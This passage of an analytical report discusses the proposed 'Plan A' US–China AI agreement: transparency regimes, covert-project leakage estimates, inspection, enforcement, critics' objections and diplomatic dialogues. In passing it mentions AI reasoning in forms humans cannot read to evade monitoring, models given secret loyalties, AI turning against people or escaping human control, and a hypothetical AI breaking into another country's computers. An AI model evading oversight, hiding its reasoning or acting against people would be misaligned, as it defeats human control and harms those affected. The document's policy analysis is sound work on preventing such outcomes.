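The last regime bans AI research that needs large amounts of computing power. Inspectors check what the chips are doing but don't need to read any code, so companies can keep their existing secrets. In the scenario, the two countries follow this regime for about six months in 2029 while they prepare the longer agreement. MIRI has proposed a similar regime as a lasting policy.

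### How publication could remove the reward for a discovery

The project argues that companies race to find better algorithms mainly because a secret algorithm gives them an advantage over competitors. Suppose a new method costs 30 to find and earns its owner 100 over a year if nobody else has it. If competitors can copy it after two months, it earns about 17, less than it cost. If they can copy it on the first day, it earns nothing extra.

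This matters most for profitable but dangerous methods, such as having a model reason in a form humans cannot read, which might work better but would be harder to monitor. Today, a company that avoids such research has to worry that a competitor is doing it in secret. Under total research transparency, the company could see that nobody was, and it would gain little from going first. Under filtered transparency, it could still hope to keep the method to itself, and it would have a reason to persuade the auditors that the method was safe.

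Publishing methods might not entirely remove the incentive to find new ones. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot publish many of their methods and keep looking for more, because cheaper training helps them even when competitors benefit too. Publication would probably weaken the incentive more for American companies whose business depends on selling access to a better model. Plan A would also have regulators in both countries limit how fast algorithms improve, so it doesn't rely on incentives alone.

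### How much would reach a covert project?

The main drawback of openness is that a covert project could use the published methods. The AI Futures Project guesses that 67% of progress in algorithms would leak under total research transparency, 47% under filtered transparency and 14% under algorithmic security. The first figure is below 100% because some progress consists of large training datasets, which would stay secret. The group calls these guesses very rough, says its members are not security experts, and does not say over what period the leaks would happen.

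To see what the percentages could mean, suppose that open projects become *g* times more efficient and that a share *s* of this progress leaks. On a logarithmic scale, the covert project becomes

gˢ

times more efficient. If open projects improve tenfold, the covert project gains 4.7 times under total research transparency, because 10 to the power 0.67 is 4.7.

One can also estimate how long the covert project would need to reach superintelligence. In one branch of the scenario, it has computing power equal to about 500,000 Nvidia H100 chips, while open research has about 100 million, or 200 times as much. The project estimates that ten times as many chips would make the final burst of AI-driven research about five times as fast. Suppose that open projects stop one year short of superintelligence and better methods are as useful as more chips. The last column shows how long the covert project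 would need to do that year's work after a tenfold improvement in open projects.

| Regime | Covert gain if open projects improve tenfold | Covert gain if they improve twofold | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | 4.7 times | 1.6 times | 14 |
| Filtered transparency | 3.0 times | 1.4 times | 19 |
| Algorithmic security | 1.4 times | 1.1 times | 32 |

Without any of the new methods, the covert project would need about 41 years. The result for total research transparency is consistent with the project's claim, reported by Alexander, that a covert project would need more than a decade. But that result depends heavily on the number of hidden chips. With 1.5 million hidden chips, which is the project's median estimate before allowing for the chance that inspectors find them, the covert project would need only about six years and could finish before 2040.

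The project's main defense is to discover fewer algorithms. Regulators would steer companies toward improving models by using more chips, which a covert project cannot copy. This helps because the regimes differ much less in the column for a twofold improvement.

The project accepts the extra leakage because it worries more about bad regulation than about covert projects. If research is public, academics and competing companies can check whether a model is safe, and officials don't have to rely on the company they are regulating. METR has struggled to get information from American companies, which supports this argument. The project also thinks that publishing each step of training would make it much harder for a company or government to give a model secret loyalties.

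### What each country would give up

The United States would give up most of its lead. Chinese developers would get American methods immediately, and the gap in chips would shrink too. In the scenario, the American share of the world's AI computing power falls from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20%, which reduces the American advantage from ten to one to less than two to one.

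In return, the United States would get time for safety research and a rival that was not racing. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo says that AI systems would more likely than not turn against people under current conditions. He also thinks that an American president or company could use superintelligence to take control of the country, which gives Americans a reason to share power over the technology even if they expect to win the race.

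China would give up secrecy about its AI projects and let foreign inspectors into its data centers. It would lose less than the United States by publishing methods, because many Chinese developers already publish theirs. Alexander thinks China could accept such an agreement because it is losing the race and an enforced tie would be an improvement.

Unlike Stafford and Trager's agreement, which keeps the leader ahead, Plan A closes the gap, and neither country wins. An American government would therefore accept Plan A only if it feared a catastrophe more than it valued coming first.

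### Would either government sign?

Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Washington is most likely to reject the terms most attractive to China, and that Beijing would see a deal that preserved the American lead as containment. He also thinks each government lacks an ability the plan requires. The Chinese state can direct companies but is badly suited to independent audits, while an American president would need Congress and the courts to accept a reorganization of private companies.

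Other critics made similar predictions. Zvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes commentators who think China would insist on equality and the United States on superiority, leaving no deal both could accept. He agrees that finding one would be difficult, but points out that governments did things during the Covid-19 pandemic that had seemed impossible shortly before.

In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the blogger 1a3orn doubts that China would see a need for such an invasive agreement. China already leads in batteries, industrial robots and electricity production, and its leaders may not expect to lose in AI. One of Plan A's authors replied that if China caught up, it would have less reason to sign but the United States would have more. This answers only half of the objection, because both governments have to want the deal at the same time. In Stafford and Trager's numerical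 example, both want it at only one size of gap.

Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to do the same. He expects a US slowdown to slow China too, because much of China's progress builds on American work. The risk depends on how much of China's progress is homegrown, the question tilmanr and Schaeffer raise.

### Inspection and enforcement

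Friedman warns that each country would have to trust the other not to use inspections for spying, which is the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. Under total research transparency, inspectors would have fewer secrets to steal because the methods would be public, but they could still learn how to attack a data center or take its weights.

The Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory, shows how careful rules can limit this problem. Bucknall and colleagues explain that the treaty fixes which sensors an aircraft may carry and how much detail they may record. The observed country can inspect the aircraft first or supply its own. Inspectors checking an AI agreement could similarly use equipment that both sides had examined. But an aircraft's camera is much simpler than the software needed to check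 what thousands of chips are doing.

That software is not ready. Alexander expects the necessary technology to take one or two years. Rodriguez and Cox report Kokotajlo's estimate that the initial equipment would cost less than $10 billion. Friedman is more skeptical because the project's own assessment found that core work on physical inspection and on preventing leaks through monitoring equipment had not started or was behind schedule. The scenario allows about three years to bring roughly 99% of the world's AI computing power under inspection.

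1a3orn objects that inspection would let governments read almost everything people ask AI systems, because most AI would run in monitored data centers and only a small amount of computing power would come with a firm promise not to keep records. One of the plan's authors replied that the plan would still work if it allowed much more private use, and even without the ban on open-weight models.

If one country breaks the agreement, Plan A relies on the other to destroy the violator's computing power. Each country's data centers would be within the other's reach, with the American ones in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada. The chips would also need regular permission from the other country to keep running. The aim is to make cheating pointless and to destroy the chips that both countries added during the pause.

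Those added chips are one of the plan's biggest dangers. Zvi notes that researcher Tom Davidson compares them to dry tinder. In the scenario, the world has about 100 times as many chips by 2033 and 10,000 times as many by 2040. The project's rule is that ten times the chips means five times the speed, so a year of AI-driven research would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Real research would be slower because some experiments take a fixed amount of time. Even so, the other country might have only days to notice that someone had restarted the race and to respond.

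China might also decide not to respond if the United States cheated. If China destroyed American data centers, the United States would destroy China's in return, so China would have a strong reason to do nothing, at least if it feared economic ruin more than American superintelligence. Fear of retaliation discourages nuclear attacks, but here it could discourage the attack that is supposed to enforce the deal. 1a3orn adds that a missile launch is easy to recognize, whereas experts would probably disagree about whether a project had become dangerous.

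1a3orn's other main complaint is that the plan has no rules for settling such disagreements. In one episode, a Chinese company finds a way for AI to keep learning after its release. American regulators want to ban it and Chinese regulators don't, so the American president and Xi Jinping argue and threaten each other until they reach a compromise. One author replied that the team had considered adding more structure, would welcome a better idea, and still thought the plan improved on the present. That may be true, but it offers little reassurance to a government deciding whether to put its data centers within a rival's reach.

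### What the authors think of its chances

According to Friedman, individual authors' estimates of the chance that Plan A happens range from 3% to 15%. Rodriguez and Cox give a range of 5% to 20% for Plan A or something like it. Lawfare notes that Kokotajlo has changed his estimate since publication.

The project also estimates a 48% chance that an agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years. Combining this with both ranges gives a roughly 2% to 10% chance that the countries will adopt such a deal and keep it working well for a decade. Kokotajlo estimates about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if they adopt it.

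These estimates are judgments by people who favor the plan, and none is based on a record of similar agreements. They argue that the plan is better than the alternatives, which could be true even if it is unlikely to be adopted. But an official with limited time might do more good by pursuing a smaller agreement that is much more likely to happen. Friedman suggests starting with crisis hotlines, shared tests for catastrophic abilities and limited access to civilian data centers.

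### Sharing only safety research

Bucknall and colleagues ask which safety research the two countries could share without helping each other build stronger AI. They identify four risks:

- The research could advance dangerous abilities everywhere.
- It could help the rival more than the country sharing it.
- It could expose sensitive information.
- Working together could give one side a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a backdoor in software that both use.

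They compare four research areas and find two especially suitable: methods for verifying AI developers' activities, and shared protocols that developers in each country can follow. A device that checks how a chip is being used does little to make a model smarter. Both countries also need to understand how the device works before they can trust its results, so secrecy would defeat its purpose. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on verification in the Joint Verification Experiment, which helped them make progress on nuclear arms control.

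Tests for whether a model can help build biological, chemical or nuclear weapons are harder to share. A good test reveals which knowledge its designers consider dangerous, and some of that knowledge is secret. This was much less of a problem with permissive action links.

Bucknall and colleagues assess the risks of cooperation but do not measure the benefits. Verification research may be safe to share but have little effect unless the two governments also make an agreement that needs verifying. The research would help prepare for Plan A or a narrower deal, and the countries could begin it before settling the terms.

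### AI safety in parallel

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, proposes "AI safety in parallel", a form of cooperation that requires no binding agreement. Each country would make its own AI safer because doing so serves its own security, whatever the other does. The two would also exchange information about new threats and about ways to test for dangerous abilities, such as designing pathogens or escaping human control.

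Sheehan proposes sharing techniques that improve safety much more than capability, such as one that makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable. If 2% more capable means getting 2% more from the same chips, the technique is worth about six days of progress at Aschenbrenner's estimate of how fast methods improve. Six days is small compared with a lead of seven months. But researchers have no common scale for safety and capability, and some techniques, such as reinforcement learning from human feedback, would probably not meet this standard.

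If exchanging technical details seems too risky, Sheehan suggests discussing general approaches to testing. He also thinks the United States could learn from China, which has four years of experience in registering and testing models under detailed regulations. American regulators could study how the system works without copying its controls on speech.

The exchange would also tell each country what precautions the other takes. Without that information, Sheehan expects leaders on both sides to assume that their rival is ignoring safety. He does not think officials should take each other's promises on trust. Detailed questions can show whether the other side understands a risk and has worked on it, though they cannot prove that it will act. Disclosing precautions should give a rival less reason to speed up than disclosing progress would, but it could still cause alarm if one side's precautions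 turned out to be poor.

Sheehan opposes using these talks to trade Chinese safety work for weaker American chip controls, because he doubts that a country would do good safety work merely as a concession. Friedman, however, includes conditional relief from export controls among the measures worth considering. Their positions are easier to reconcile if the countries keep talks about testing separate from talks about inspections. Both sides benefit from exchanges about testing, so neither needs a concession to take part, but China might reasonably ask for something in return for admitting inspectors.

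### The US–China dialogues

Researchers already cooperate much more than the two governments do. Bucknall and colleagues report that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the largest foreign source of coauthors on American researchers' AI safety papers, although most of those papers have no foreign coauthor. Scientists from both countries also meet in unofficial talks, called Track II dialogues. One series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, has produced joint statements calling for cooperation. Participants can explore ideas without committing their governments, but they cannot offer government secrets or promise inspections.

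AI first became a subject of summit meetings in 2023, when Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping discussed it. Officials held talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, the two presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The agreement did not require either country to reveal anything about its AI, which probably made it easier to reach.

After Donald Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to set up an AI dialogue. They went further when Xi visited Washington in September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which describe a dialogue about risks and benefits and a separate channel for communicating about AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the countries also agreed to speed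 up work on military crisis communications.

The American and Chinese announcements differ slightly. The White House called the technology "super intelligence" and said the leaders had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese announcement calls it AI. The next exchange was due by November according to the American announcement (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026) and in November according to the Chinese one (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). Neither commits either country to share research, admit inspectors or slow down.

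The incident channel could still help if, for example, an AI system broke into computers in the other country and that country's government had to decide whether this was an accident or an attack. But a warning about an accident may also reveal how capable the system is. Ding's remedy of warning defenders in confidence works less well here, because the recipient is the rival government. Officials could reduce the problem by agreeing in advance to report what happened, which systems are at risk and how to protect them, but not the model's other abilities or how its developer trained it.
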